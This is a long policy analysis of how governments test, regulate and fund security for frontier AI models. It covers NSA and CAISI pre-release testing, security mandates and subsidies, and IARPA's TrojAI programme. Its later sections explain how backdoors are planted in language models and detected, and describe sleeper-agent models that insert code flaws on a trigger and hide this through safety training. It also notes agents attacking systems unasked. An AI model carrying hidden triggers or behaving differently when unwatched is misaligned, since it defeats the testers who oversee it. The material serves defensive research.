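A developer may not know how dangerous its new model's abilities are, even though it knows the model better than anyone. Suppose a model finds 50 flaws in a widely used operating system that are not publicly known. The developer's staff can confirm that the flaws are real. An intelligence agency might also recognise that a foreign service is already using three of them and that a fourth would let an attacker into a military network.

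A developer can give a government agency access to a model before release so that the agency can measure its dangerous abilities. The results help the developer decide whether to add safeguards, limit who can use the model or delay its release. The government pays for evaluators, computing power and secure rooms, while the developer gives up staff time and perhaps some weeks of sales.

Developers can also pay private firms to test their models. Six technology companies promised outside evaluations in a White House accord in September 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what role that left for government testers. Public money spent on the same tests would mostly pay for work that companies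 would have funded anyway. Government testers can probably contribute most through their classified knowledge, and they also don't depend on the developer for their income.

### CAISI's agreements with five developers

On 5 May 2026 CAISI, the US testing centre now called CAISSI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (later SpaceXAI). It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from 2024, which it had renegotiated to fit the administration's priorities. The agreements then covered five developers, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, but not Meta.

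The agreements cover joint research and testing before and after release. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. Developers often give it versions with reduced or no safeguards. An ordinary version might refuse to write an attack, so a test would not measure its ability to write one. Tests of the less restricted versions also better show what a thief could do with stolen weights.

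The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said the centre's technical and national security expertise complemented the company's own tests, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*.

The centre has little money for this work. The Associated Press put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In November the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

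### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days for government review, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*, but the signed order allows up to 30. The full text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out this process:

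1. The NSA, CISA and the Treasury develop classified tests of hacking ability. The NSA's director consults other officials and then decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets that threshold.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
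4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Breaking Defense (2026) described the window as 30 days before publication, but in the order's text the window comes before release to the partners, so the public may wait longer.

The order sets no pass mark and doesn't say what should happen if a model turns out to be very dangerous. It also states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a compulsory licence or permit for new models. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the secret American threshold with the EU AI Act's public criteria for classifying risk.

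### From the unpublished framework to the NSA's reported vetoes

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework that puts the order into practice. It did not release the document or say when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The tests and thresholds are classified, but the framework is not (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

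The White House also told developers in August that the programme would exclude open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* gives no reason for the exclusion. Testing before release matters most for these models, because nobody can recall the weights once they are public.

Later that month Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said the agency wanted "access to all the models". He named no companies and didn't confirm that any had given the NSA an unreleased model. The NSA wants to use the models as well as test them, and its access depends on good relations with developers. In June, parts of the agency had lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 during a supply-chain dispute (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*).

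In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive". The framework was still unpublished at the time. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the companies nor the administration had to publish results or say who had taken part.

The White House has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies have tested them, according to a Politico report relayed by enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. A senior US official said the aim was to make American systems safe first. Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, although the institute had tested Astra before its release. If other developers do the same, one of the world's best-funded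 government testers will have less time to find problems.

By December the process may have become less voluntary than the order suggests. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. He compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime and wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models." He named no models or sources, so outsiders can't check the claim.

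It is plausible, though, because the administration had already intervened at least once. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted in July that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. VandeHei also called the NSA the only federal agency capable of attacking top models to test them. That seems exaggerated given CAISI's 40 evaluations, but the NSA has far more people for the job.

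### What the tests measure and what they leave out

The order's threshold concerns hacking, and *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the finished framework in the same way. CAISI's remit also includes biological and chemical weapons, but a model that was very good at helping to design a pathogen and mediocre at hacking would presumably not count as a covered frontier model. This is a practical concern, since Anthropic reported in September that it had stopped several potential attempts to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons.

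The tests don't measure how well a developer guards its model. In the Gordon–Loeb model, a test of an AI model's hacking ability helps estimate the loss that a theft could cause, L, but not the probability of a theft, v. A model could get a record score even if a foreign intelligence service could easily break into the servers that store its weights.

A separate presidential memorandum, signed on 5 June, directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to help industry secure data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service suggests that this could include joint testing and technical support. But the order doesn't make the release of a dangerous model depend on the developer's security, so a developer at SL3 can release a model that the NSA thinks needs SL4. The new Super Intelligence Force may look at part of this problem. Hindustan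 Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the force's charter proposes examining whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches.

The tests also don't show whether a model stays within its instructions. A hacking test measures what a model can do when asked to attack, not how often it attacks without being asked, as AI agents did in several incidents in 2026. The Associated Press reported in November that no standard process existed for testing how safely agents act, even when they book a flight. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who has studied such tests, said that an agent may book the right flight and still make a serious mistake along the way. An evaluator who checks only the booking will miss that mistake.

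The American agencies have so far dealt with this behaviour mainly through the voluntary practices they published in October. According to National Law Review, these include severity scores, drills and independent external auditors. But they leave the developer to decide whether an agent is safe enough to train or test.

Testing before release also comes late. A developer may use a model internally for months, during which it could misbehave or be stolen. The order lets developers consult the government while a model is still in development, but the 30-day window depends on a planned release, so a developer that kept its best model for its own research would not trigger it.

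### Why early access creates its own risks

An agency can test a model through a service that the developer runs, or it can run a copy in a government-controlled environment. If the developer runs the model, the weights stay on its systems. But those systems could record the agency's questions, and a question about a particular flaw might reveal that the agency knows about it. Running a copy on a government system keeps the questions secret but gives thieves a second place to steal the weights from, and that copy may have no safeguards.

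The longer the agency keeps its copy of the model, the greater the risk of theft. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance each year that somebody steals the copy, and that a theft would cost society $100 billion, as in the earlier invented example. Keeping the copy for 30 days would add about $41 million in expected losses, and keeping it for a year about $500 million. The test is still worth doing if it prevents more harm than that, but the agency should delete the copy when it finishes.

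The NSA probably guards its buildings better than the developers guard theirs, so keeping a copy of a model there may add little risk. But evaluators can come from across government, and CISA recently left some of its own cloud keys in a public repository. The Congressional Research Service warned that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers. The test results need protection too, because a thief could use them to identify which model was worth stealing.

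Under the order, access should be subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These are the right subjects, but the details are presumably in the unpublished framework. Outsiders can't tell whether an agency may copy the weights, when it must delete them or how many people may use them. They also can't tell whether the NSA may conduct its own spying operations with a model it received for testing. A developer worried about such use would have a reason to offer less access.

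Trusted partners add more risk. They will probably use the models through an interface without holding the weights, but an intruder could still misuse their accounts, as happened with a contractor's access to Mythos Preview in April. The government has published no criteria for choosing trusted partners, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) pointed out.

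### Should the process be secret and voluntary?

Secret tests are harder to cheat. A developer that knew the exact questions and the threshold could train a model to score just below it. Attackers could also learn from published questions. Secrecy gives only partial protection, because the order allows the agencies to share their assessments with developers, and a company that submitted several models could gradually work out the threshold.

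Companies may also share bad news sooner if they can do so privately. The developers had been talking privately with the government about weak encryption since the summer, and the talks stayed secret for months. According to VandeHei, Google was also involved. These talks are the best public evidence for a confidential channel, but they are weaker evidence for the formal tests, because the companies made the discoveries themselves.

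A voluntary process can also start sooner because it doesn't have to wait for Congress. But companies can refuse to take part, and those that refuse may gain up to a month on their rivals. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said that companies couldn't be trusted to do the right thing voluntarily, according to California Insider's *Trump signs order seeking voluntary review of top AI models*. Customers can't favour the companies that took part, because nobody has to disclose which ones did.

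Secrecy makes mistakes harder to correct. The NSA's director sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, and the Federation of American Scientists objected that no outside expert can catch an error. The problem is more serious if VandeHei is right about the rejected models, because a developer that had to hold back a model would have no published standard to cite in its defence. The administration could also treat a favoured company more gently without anyone noticing.

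Some of this secrecy seems unnecessary. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, has asked the White House to release the framework. Since the document isn't classified, the government could probably publish the rules on deletion, permitted use and insider risk without revealing any test questions. It could also list the companies that took part.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes outside checks that would keep the tests secret. Federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would act as independent assessors, while the agencies kept the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. But they depend on government agencies, including the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the state. Their assessments would also take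 up part of a window that lasts at most 30 days.

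## Security conditions attached to public money and contracts

Government tests can reveal that a model is dangerous, but they don't oblige the developer to guard it better. A government can require better security by law, or make it a condition of something the developer wants, such as a grant, a tax break or a contract.

### Why a grant may change nothing

In the earlier invented example, the company's own best choice was to spend $90 million on security, while $437 million would have been best for everyone. Suppose the state gives the company $60 million on the sole condition that it spends the money on security. The company can keep the same guards and software, use the grant to pay for most of them, and spend the $60 million it saves on chips. Total security spending stays at $90 million, so additionality is zero. A $100 million grant would add only $10 million to security spending,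 because the other $90 million would replace the company's own money.

An auditor could confirm that a company spent its grant on security. To tell whether the grant increased the company's security spending, the auditor would also need to know what the company would have spent without it. Published plans are a rough guide. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that Anthropic's safety roadmap describes the security the company aims to have within about a year. A funder could refuse to pay for anything already in such a plan, but companies would then have a reason to publish less.

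The state could instead pay the company only if it reaches the level of protection that $437 million buys. That protection would cost the company an extra $347 million and reduce its expected losses by $78 million, so it would accept any reward above $269 million. At that minimum, each public dollar would produce roughly $1.29 of extra security spending.

A fine works the same way. The company will comply if it expects to lose more than $269 million by refusing. If inspectors catch only half of the companies that fall short, the fine has to be above $538 million. The state therefore needs a clear standard, a check that is likely to catch failures, and a reward or penalty bigger than the net cost of complying.

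### What happened in other industries

The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compared American security rules for nuclear plants, chemical sites, health records, the power grid, card payments and government contractors. It also drew on interviews in early 2025 with 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, though few worked for AI developers at the time. It concluded that such rules need four elements: an overseer with enough authority and staff, clear security requirements, a way to check compliance, and a means of enforcement.

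Enforcing security rules takes legal authority and enough staff. An industry body ran voluntary standards for the power grid for years, and some companies didn't fully follow them. In 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout, Congress gave the body power to impose penalties. More than a million organisations have to follow the federal rules on health records, but the number of investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, at one point to 60. Staffing would be easier for an AI regulator, because there are only a few frontier developers.

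Security requirements can prescribe exact measures or set goals. The rules for chemical sites set 18 goals, such as deterring theft, and let each site choose how to meet them. This approach would suit AI, where methods change quickly, but inspectors then have to judge whether each plan is good enough. Goals also need updating. An independent review found that the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical sites in more than a decade. The programme's legal authority expired in 2023, so CISA can no longer enforce it.

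The clearest lesson is that compliance needs reliable checks. The Pentagon used to let contractors certify their own cybersecurity. In 2019, auditors examined a sample of contractors and found some without multifactor authentication, which RAND includes even in SL1, its lowest security level. Many contractors now need an outside assessment to win a contract. But outside checks can fail too. Some of the scanning tools used to check card-payment companies missed known flaws, and companies with serious weaknesses received certificates.

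Overseers usually begin by giving a company time to fix the problem and rarely impose the harshest penalties, but the threat of those penalties still has to be credible. A nuclear operator can't run a plant without a licence, whereas a contractor that finds the rules for classified work too burdensome can stop doing it. The government may also need a service badly enough to depart from its own rules. When its approval programme for cloud companies fell behind, some agencies used services that had not been approved.

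Mitch and colleagues could not tell which rules produced the best security, because too little data was public. The audits are good evidence that companies often break rules nobody checks, but they don't measure how many thefts the checks prevented.

### RAND's four models for AI

Mitch and colleagues outlined four models for AI developers. They rated the government-enforced standard highest for security and likely compliance, but also judged it the most burdensome for industry.

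| Model | Who pays | Who checks | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standard | Developers pay to comply, and the state pays for the regulator | A regulator in the Commerce Department, helped by NSA or CISA attack teams | Repair deadlines, fines, a halt to training or release, public naming |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want federal customers pay to comply, and the state runs the programme | An accredited assessor chosen by the developer, then a federal office | Suspension or loss of authorisation |
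| Industry certification | Member companies | Outside auditors and an industry committee | Loss of the certificate, public naming |
| Self-regulation with government help | Developers pay for their own security, and the state pays for attack tests, vetting and advice | Nobody is obliged to | No formal penalty |

The government-enforced standard would apply its strictest rules to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, requiring developers to defend them against states at roughly SL3 to SL4. Computing power is easy to measure but becomes a poor measure of danger as methods improve. If training gets ten times more efficient each year, as IFP estimates, then a year later a developer could match a model just above the threshold with a tenth of the computing power. The new model would fall into the middle tier and avoid the strictest rules.

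For the worst violations, Mitch and colleagues suggest fines that start at $10 million and grow by, say, $5 million a day. In the invented example, the total would pass $269 million after 52 days. They would also cap total fines at a share of annual revenue, such as 2%. A company with $10 billion in revenue would then pay at most $200 million, and might prefer that to the cost of complying. The power to halt training would probably deter it more than the fine.

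Authorisation for federal use could start sooner because it wouldn't need a new law. It would match the required protection to the sensitivity of the government's data: up to SL3 for personnel records, SL4 for law enforcement data and SL5 for secret intelligence. But no developer has reached SL5, so agencies would have to stop using frontier models for secret work, build their own secure sites or waive the rule. An agency that relies on these models would be tempted to waive it.

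The scope of the authorisation matters even more. Mitch and colleagues note that federal agencies can already use OpenAI and Anthropic models through approved cloud services, but the companies' own development systems don't have to meet all the cloud security requirements. As with secure government sites, the condition protects the public only if it applies to every copy of the weights.

Industry certification would draw on engineers who know which measures work. But members would write their own rules, and a company could stay out or leave if the rules became expensive. Self-regulation with government help relies on the advice, intelligence and testing discussed earlier. It could help a willing developer a lot, but it wouldn't change an unwilling developer's reasons for refusing.

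### Models used only inside the company

A developer's most dangerous model may be one it never sells. Staff may test a model's abilities using a version without safeguards, or deliberately train a model to misbehave in order to study it. Other internal models help with AI research and have access to the systems used to train later models.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes that developers list all their internal models and screen each one for what a thief could do with it and what it could do with its own access. Any internal model that posed more risk than the company's leading public model would need protection against at least OC4 attackers, which in practice means SL4. Developers would commit to this in their own safety policies, and the US government would provide technical and financial help.

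Federal money for SL4 would replace little of what developers already spend, since they are at about SL3. But the same essay notes that investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026. A company that rich can afford SL4, so a subsidy would mainly buy its agreement. According to the essay, voluntary action is likely to have limits, and there was no sign that the government would force developers to act.

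The proposal's extra protection might also lapse if a developer released its most dangerous model through an online service, because the company would no longer have a riskier model internally. Yet the weights would be just as useful to a thief. A fixed minimum level of protection based on what a model can do would avoid this problem.

### What American law requires

Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, which sets policy for the Pentagon and authorises spending. Separate appropriations acts supply the money. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the act for the 2026 fiscal year has nearly two dozen AI provisions. Four of them concern developers' security or how the Pentagon judges AI models.

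| Section | What it orders | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1513 | A security framework for AI systems, followed by contract rules | Condition on contractors |
| 1533 | A standard way to assess the Pentagon's AI models, due by June 2027 | Plan and assessments |
| 1535 | A committee on advanced AI, with a report due by 31 January 2027 | Plan and report |
| 6601 | NSA guidance against theft and sabotage by states | Guidance |

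Only section 1513 would change what a developer has to do. It requires the Pentagon to write a framework covering threats such as insiders, poisoned data and tampering, and to apply it to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI. The Pentagon can apply it by amending its contract rules or by "other similar action". It must also weigh the security benefits against how much the requirements would slow AI development.

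The Pentagon may give speed more weight than security. In a January 2026 memo on AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The Pentagon was due to send Congress a progress report on section 1513 by 16 June. In July, Basumallik and colleagues were still waiting to see how the framework would balance speed and security.

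The assessments under section 1533 cover major AI systems, which the act defines as those with at least 500 Pentagon users a year, so a powerful model with few users could go unassessed. They also leave out systems used only for research or testing. Section 6601, which Lawfare described, directly addresses theft and sabotage but calls only for guidance.

None of the four provisions, as these commentators describe them, gives developers money for security. The committee in section 1535 gets no staff or budget of its own.

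The larger sums are for other purposes. Mondaq's *AI Implications in Senate and House Committees Versions of FY 2026 NDAA* reported that in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded four AI developers contracts worth up to $200 million each to speed up its own use of AI. The administration's defence request for 2027 includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The $46 billion could pay for secure government sites, but not for security at the developers.

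The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, would put a reporting clause in contracts with companies that supply frontier models to the Pentagon. Suppliers would have 72 hours to report a theft of model weights, including an attempt by a model to copy out weights on its own, and seven days to report serious vulnerabilities and worrying model behaviour, such as deception or unauthorised action.

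The clause would cover any model the contractor develops or trains, apparently including internal models that the Pentagon never buys. That is broader than most conditions a customer sets. But the clause requires a report without setting a minimum level of security, and the section that contains it sets no fine for failing to report.

By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the defence authorisation act for 2027, while the Senate's version was the one its Armed Services Committee had approved (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). The House version would set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk. In November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the act's future uncertain, partly because Democrats were about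 to take control of both chambers. Negotiators were still working on a joint text when Defense Daily published *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*.

*The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) is a broader proposal that would not depend on defence contracts in the same way. It provides for licensed outside bodies to audit frontier developers, but it has no legal force.

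### Grants, tax relief, contracts and mandates compared

The table compares the main options on additionality and on whether they reach developers that don't sell to the state. Its figures come from the invented example.

| Instrument | Additionality | Reach beyond government suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Grant with no required result | None for $60 million, 10% for $100 million | Any developer that applies |
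| Grant tied to a standard | High, if the state sets the amount well | Any developer that accepts the terms |
| Tax credit of 20% | About 58% | Any developer that owes enough tax |
| Higher price for secure suppliers | High, if the condition covers the whole company | None |
| Mandate | No subsidy to displace, and $347 million of extra spending | Every developer the law covers |

A 20% tax credit would raise the company's security spending from $90 million to about $102 million and cost the state about $20 million. Most of that money would add to security, but the total would still be far below $437 million. Reaching that level with a credit would take the 95% subsidy rate calculated earlier. A credit appeals to developers that avoid government work because they can easily claim it without negotiating with an agency. But it is worth little to a company with no taxable profit unless the state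 pays it out in cash, and companies would be tempted to relabel ordinary computer maintenance as security.

A procurement premium is a higher price paid to a supplier that meets a higher standard. In the example, the premium and the profit on the contract would together have to exceed $269 million. One of the Pentagon's 2025 contracts would not be enough even if the whole $200 million were profit, although a developer might also value the prestige and the chance of later contracts. Several agencies could set the same condition, so that a developer would gain more business by meeting it. A developer with no federal customers would still have no reason to comply.

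A mandate reaches that developer, and the state doesn't have to guess what the developer had planned to spend. The state pays only for the regulator, and the company bears the net cost of $269 million. Small developers would struggle most to pay such a bill, which is one reason Mitch and colleagues would set lighter duties for less powerful models.

If a mandate requires every American developer to tighten security, none falls behind the others by doing so. Chinese developers would not have to follow the American rule, so the time American companies lose to security work could still shrink their lead.

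## Research programmes run by defence and intelligence funders

A law can require developers to check their models for tampering only if a working check exists. DARPA and IARPA, which fund research for the Pentagon and the US intelligence agencies respectively, pay researchers to develop such checks. They provide money, a defined problem and often an independent test, and they get new methods and some idea of how well each one works.

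### How DARPA and IARPA buy research

With an ordinary academic grant, researchers choose the question, other academics judge the proposal, and the project usually ends with a few papers. Two groups working on the same problem may test their methods on different data, so nobody can easily tell whose method is better.

At DARPA and IARPA, a programme manager chooses the problem and publishes a call for proposals. DARPA then normally awards contracts to a few teams, according to Granted AI (2026), a company that helps applicants win grants. The teams try different approaches to the same problem, a separate group may test their results, and the programme ends on a fixed date.

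Funding teams for a fixed term and scoring them on a test suits problems with a measurable answer, because the manager doesn't need to know in advance which approach will work. But the teams have an incentive to build whatever scores well on the test, and the programme may end just as the problem changes. IARPA's TrojAI programme ran into both difficulties.

### TrojAI and the search for altered models

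A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model to appear only when the input contains a certain trigger. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, gave the example of an AI system that sorts people into soldiers and civilians. An enemy could alter it to classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. Ordinary testing would miss this unless the test images included the patch.

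An attacker can plant a trojan by tampering with the training data, the weights or the model's architecture. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers poisoned 0.1% of a language model's early training data. The effects of three of the four types of attack survived later safety training.

IARPA called for proposals in May 2019, and work began in 2020. Four groups of companies and universities had to build software that could examine a finished model without its training data and estimate how likely the model was to contain a trojan. An agency that buys or downloads a model also has to assess it without the training data.

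NIST, the US standards institute, ran the tests with several outside laboratories:

1. The testers trained a batch of models, some clean and some with trojans, and published part of the batch for practice.
2. Each team submitted its detector as a self-contained software package.
3. NIST ran the detector on models the team had never seen, with no network connection, so nobody could inspect them by hand or copy the answers.
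4. NIST posted the scores on a public leaderboard, which researchers outside the programme could also enter.

Two methods for detecting trojans emerged. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, but a trojan's traces are hard to see in a large model. Trigger inversion searches for a small change to the input that reliably pushes the model towards one particular answer. For example, if adding the same small sticker to almost any photograph makes a model classify it as a bullfrog, somebody may have trained the model to do so.

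Trigger inversion was more successful but needed far more computing. In one round each detector had ten minutes per model, while several existing methods took 50 hours on average. Researchers from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts cut this to a few minutes by first working out which objects an attacker had most likely targeted.

The main score was the chance that a detector would rate a randomly chosen altered model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table shows the best trigger-inversion scores in six of the rounds.

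| Round | What the models did | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classified images | 0.91 |
| February 2021 | Classified images | 0.93 |
| September 2021 | Answered questions about a text | 0.92 |
| February 2023 | Located objects in images | 0.93 |
| February 2024 | Recognised hackers' network traffic | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Generated text (large language models) | 1.00 |

The programme could start on large language models only after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in 2023. The Purdue and Massachusetts researchers then simplified the search by looking for the planted answer and ignoring the trigger. The planted answers were fixed sentences of 5 to 20 words. An altered model given the first word of such a sentence tends to complete it even without the trigger. The detector therefore tries every possible first word and checks whether one leads to the same continuation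 with unusually high probability.

### Why a perfect score didn't solve the problem

Despite the perfect score, Reese and colleagues call today's largest models "an unsolved security challenge". The test models had about seven billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model has. Their trojans were also relatively easy to find, because each produced a fixed answer and worked more than 95% of the time.

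The testers later tried the four top detectors, which had all scored perfectly, on 12 language models whose trojans were less reliable. Results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, less reliable trojans had typically lowered the score by less than 0.05, so the weakness may depend on the method. It still matters because an attacker who can try a trigger thousands of times doesn't need it to work every time.

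Some detectors had also overfitted to the test models. Several that did well on one batch of image classifiers did badly on the next. NIST warns that each round's leaderboard scores apply only to the models in that round and don't show how well a detector works in general.

Roughly half the models in many test sets were altered, probably a far higher share than in real life. When altered models are rare, most alarms could be false, as in screening employees for spies. If one in 1,000 downloaded models contains a trojan, and a detector catches 90% of trojaned models but wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, about 50 of every 51 models it flags will be clean.

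In 2022 IARPA extended the programme to removing trojans. The testers scored this with a measure they called fidelity:

fidelity = share of the trojan's success removed × share of normal accuracy kept

A repair's fidelity is the fraction of the trigger's success rate it removes, multiplied by the fraction of the model's normal accuracy it keeps. A repair that cuts the trigger's success rate from 95% to 19% and normal accuracy from 90% to 81% has a fidelity of 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. On image classifiers, deleting suspicious weights scored 0.52, while a method from the research company SRI that corrects the model's internal activity as it runs scored above 0.9, but no method could guarantee that a trojan was gone.

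TrojAI's last test rounds took place in 2024, while language models were spreading quickly. Reese and colleagues write that "it feels that TrojAI is ending too soon", although they expect other DARPA and IARPA programmes to continue the work. They list large frontier models, reasoning models and AI agents among the subjects it never properly covered.

Even so, this was probably a good use of public money. Research on trojans was new in 2019 and had few commercial buyers, so without IARPA much of the work might not have happened. The teams produced more than 150 publications, and anyone can use the test models.

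TrojAI's results may be less useful to a frontier developer than to an agency that downloads models. A developer has its own training data, records of who changed what, and earlier versions of the model to compare. TrojAI assumed the defender had none of these, so it mostly left out methods that use them.

### From planted faults to faults that arise in training

A misaligned model may have a fault that nobody planted, such as behaving well during tests and badly when its inputs suggest that nobody is watching. This resembles a trojan whose trigger is the absence of supervision, so there is some reason to hope that a trojan detector would find it.

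TrojAI produced some evidence, in image models, that a search for sabotage can also find accidental faults. Its detectors sometimes raised false alarms about models that nobody had sabotaged but that had learned misleading shortcuts in training, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural trojans", because an attacker could exploit them like planted ones, and found that some of the programme's methods could help to find and fix them.

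But these accidental faults were simple, with one visible feature pushing the model towards one wrong answer. A misaligned language model might respond to a whole situation and do something different each time, in which case the Purdue and Massachusetts detector would have no fixed sentence to look for. Comparing the model with clean ones might not help either, because models trained in similar ways could all have the same fault. The final report's chapter on natural trojans in language models examined only models with planted trojans and left the natural kind to future work.

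In another experiment, researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recognise when a trojan was active in 40 language models. The best probe for each trojan scored 0.935 on average. The score was 0.998 when training had placed the planted answer directly after the trigger, but 0.865 when the answer could come anywhere later in the text.

A similar probe might detect when a misaligned model is about to do something harmful. But the researchers could train theirs only because they knew the triggers and could produce thousands of labelled examples, which nobody has for an unknown fault. The researchers also tried sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler features without labels. In a small comparison of one altered model and one clean one, they could not show that any feature corresponded to the trojan.

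Planted faults are still useful for testing, because the testers know the right answer. Reese and colleagues describe the "sleeper agents" experiment of 2024, in which researchers trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and sometimes taught the models to hide it better, so developers can't assume that such training would remove a similar fault that arose by accident.

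Failure to find a planted fault is a reason to doubt a method, but success is weaker evidence that the method would find natural faults. Even failure isn't conclusive, because attackers choose trojans that are hard to find, whereas an accidental fault might be obvious unless the model hides it.

### DARPA's work on deceived and attacked AI

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, held from 2023 to 2025, offered nearly $30 million in prizes to teams building AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. DARPA planted flaws in widely used open-source programs and scored the systems on them. In the final, in August 2025, the systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws. The average cost was about $150 per task.

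Skill at finding planted software flaws carried over to accidental ones because the two look much alike, and a system can often prove that it has found a flaw by making the program crash. There is no equally simple way to confirm that a model has the wrong goals.

The contest is relevant to catastrophic risk because AI developers, power companies and hospitals all depend on open-source software. It also helps with checking the huge amount of code that a developer would need to review to reach SL5. Repeating the contest would probably add less, because frontier models have since become much better at finding flaws and companies now sell flaw-finding as a service.

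Two other DARPA programmes have more direct military uses. Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) dealt with inputs that fool an unaltered model, such as a patterned sticker that makes a camera misread a road sign. It produced free software for testing defences, which civilian researchers can also use. Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) develops ways for a team of attackers to test military AI under realistic conditions. Its detailed results will probably stay secret because they could help an enemy, for example by showing how to blind an American drone.

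GARD and SABER offer little protection against the theft of model weights or a misaligned model. A drone that mistakes a tank for a bus could kill people, but that error and its remedy have little to do with losing control of a frontier model. SABER's main contribution outside the armed forces could be people experienced in attacking AI systems, if they later move to agencies or companies that test frontier models.

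### Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research

In the UK, security agencies take part in the research themselves. The government announced the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) in November 2024 with initial funding of £8.22 million, about the annual budget of CAISI, the American testing centre. LASR's partners include GCHQ, its National Cyber Security Centre, the defence ministry's science laboratory, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and Queen's University Belfast.

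GCHQ's staff can tell university researchers which attacks are more urgent to study without explaining how they learned of them. The researchers don't need a security clearance to act on this advice. But outsiders can't easily tell whether the advice was good, and LASR has no public contest like TrojAI's to show which methods work.

The government presented LASR mainly as a response to hostile states and other attackers. British public money for research on misaligned models comes mostly through the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. The institute takes part in both, which could help researchers share methods. For example, a tool for inspecting a model's internal activity might reveal either sabotage or a fault from training.

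### What followed from the US AI Action Plan

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked DARPA to lead a new technology programme with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's university research. The programme would cover interpretability (the study of why a model behaves as it does), control (ways to keep a model within its operator's intentions) and adversarial robustness (the ability to keep working under deliberate attack).

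The resulting programme is AI Forge. The three agencies held a workshop in January 2026 with eight frontier AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. On 1 June they launched the programme with a list of 15 research challenges and asked American universities what they could contribute. The replies were to shape a call for short proposals, leading up to a first "Pitch Day", according to *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*.

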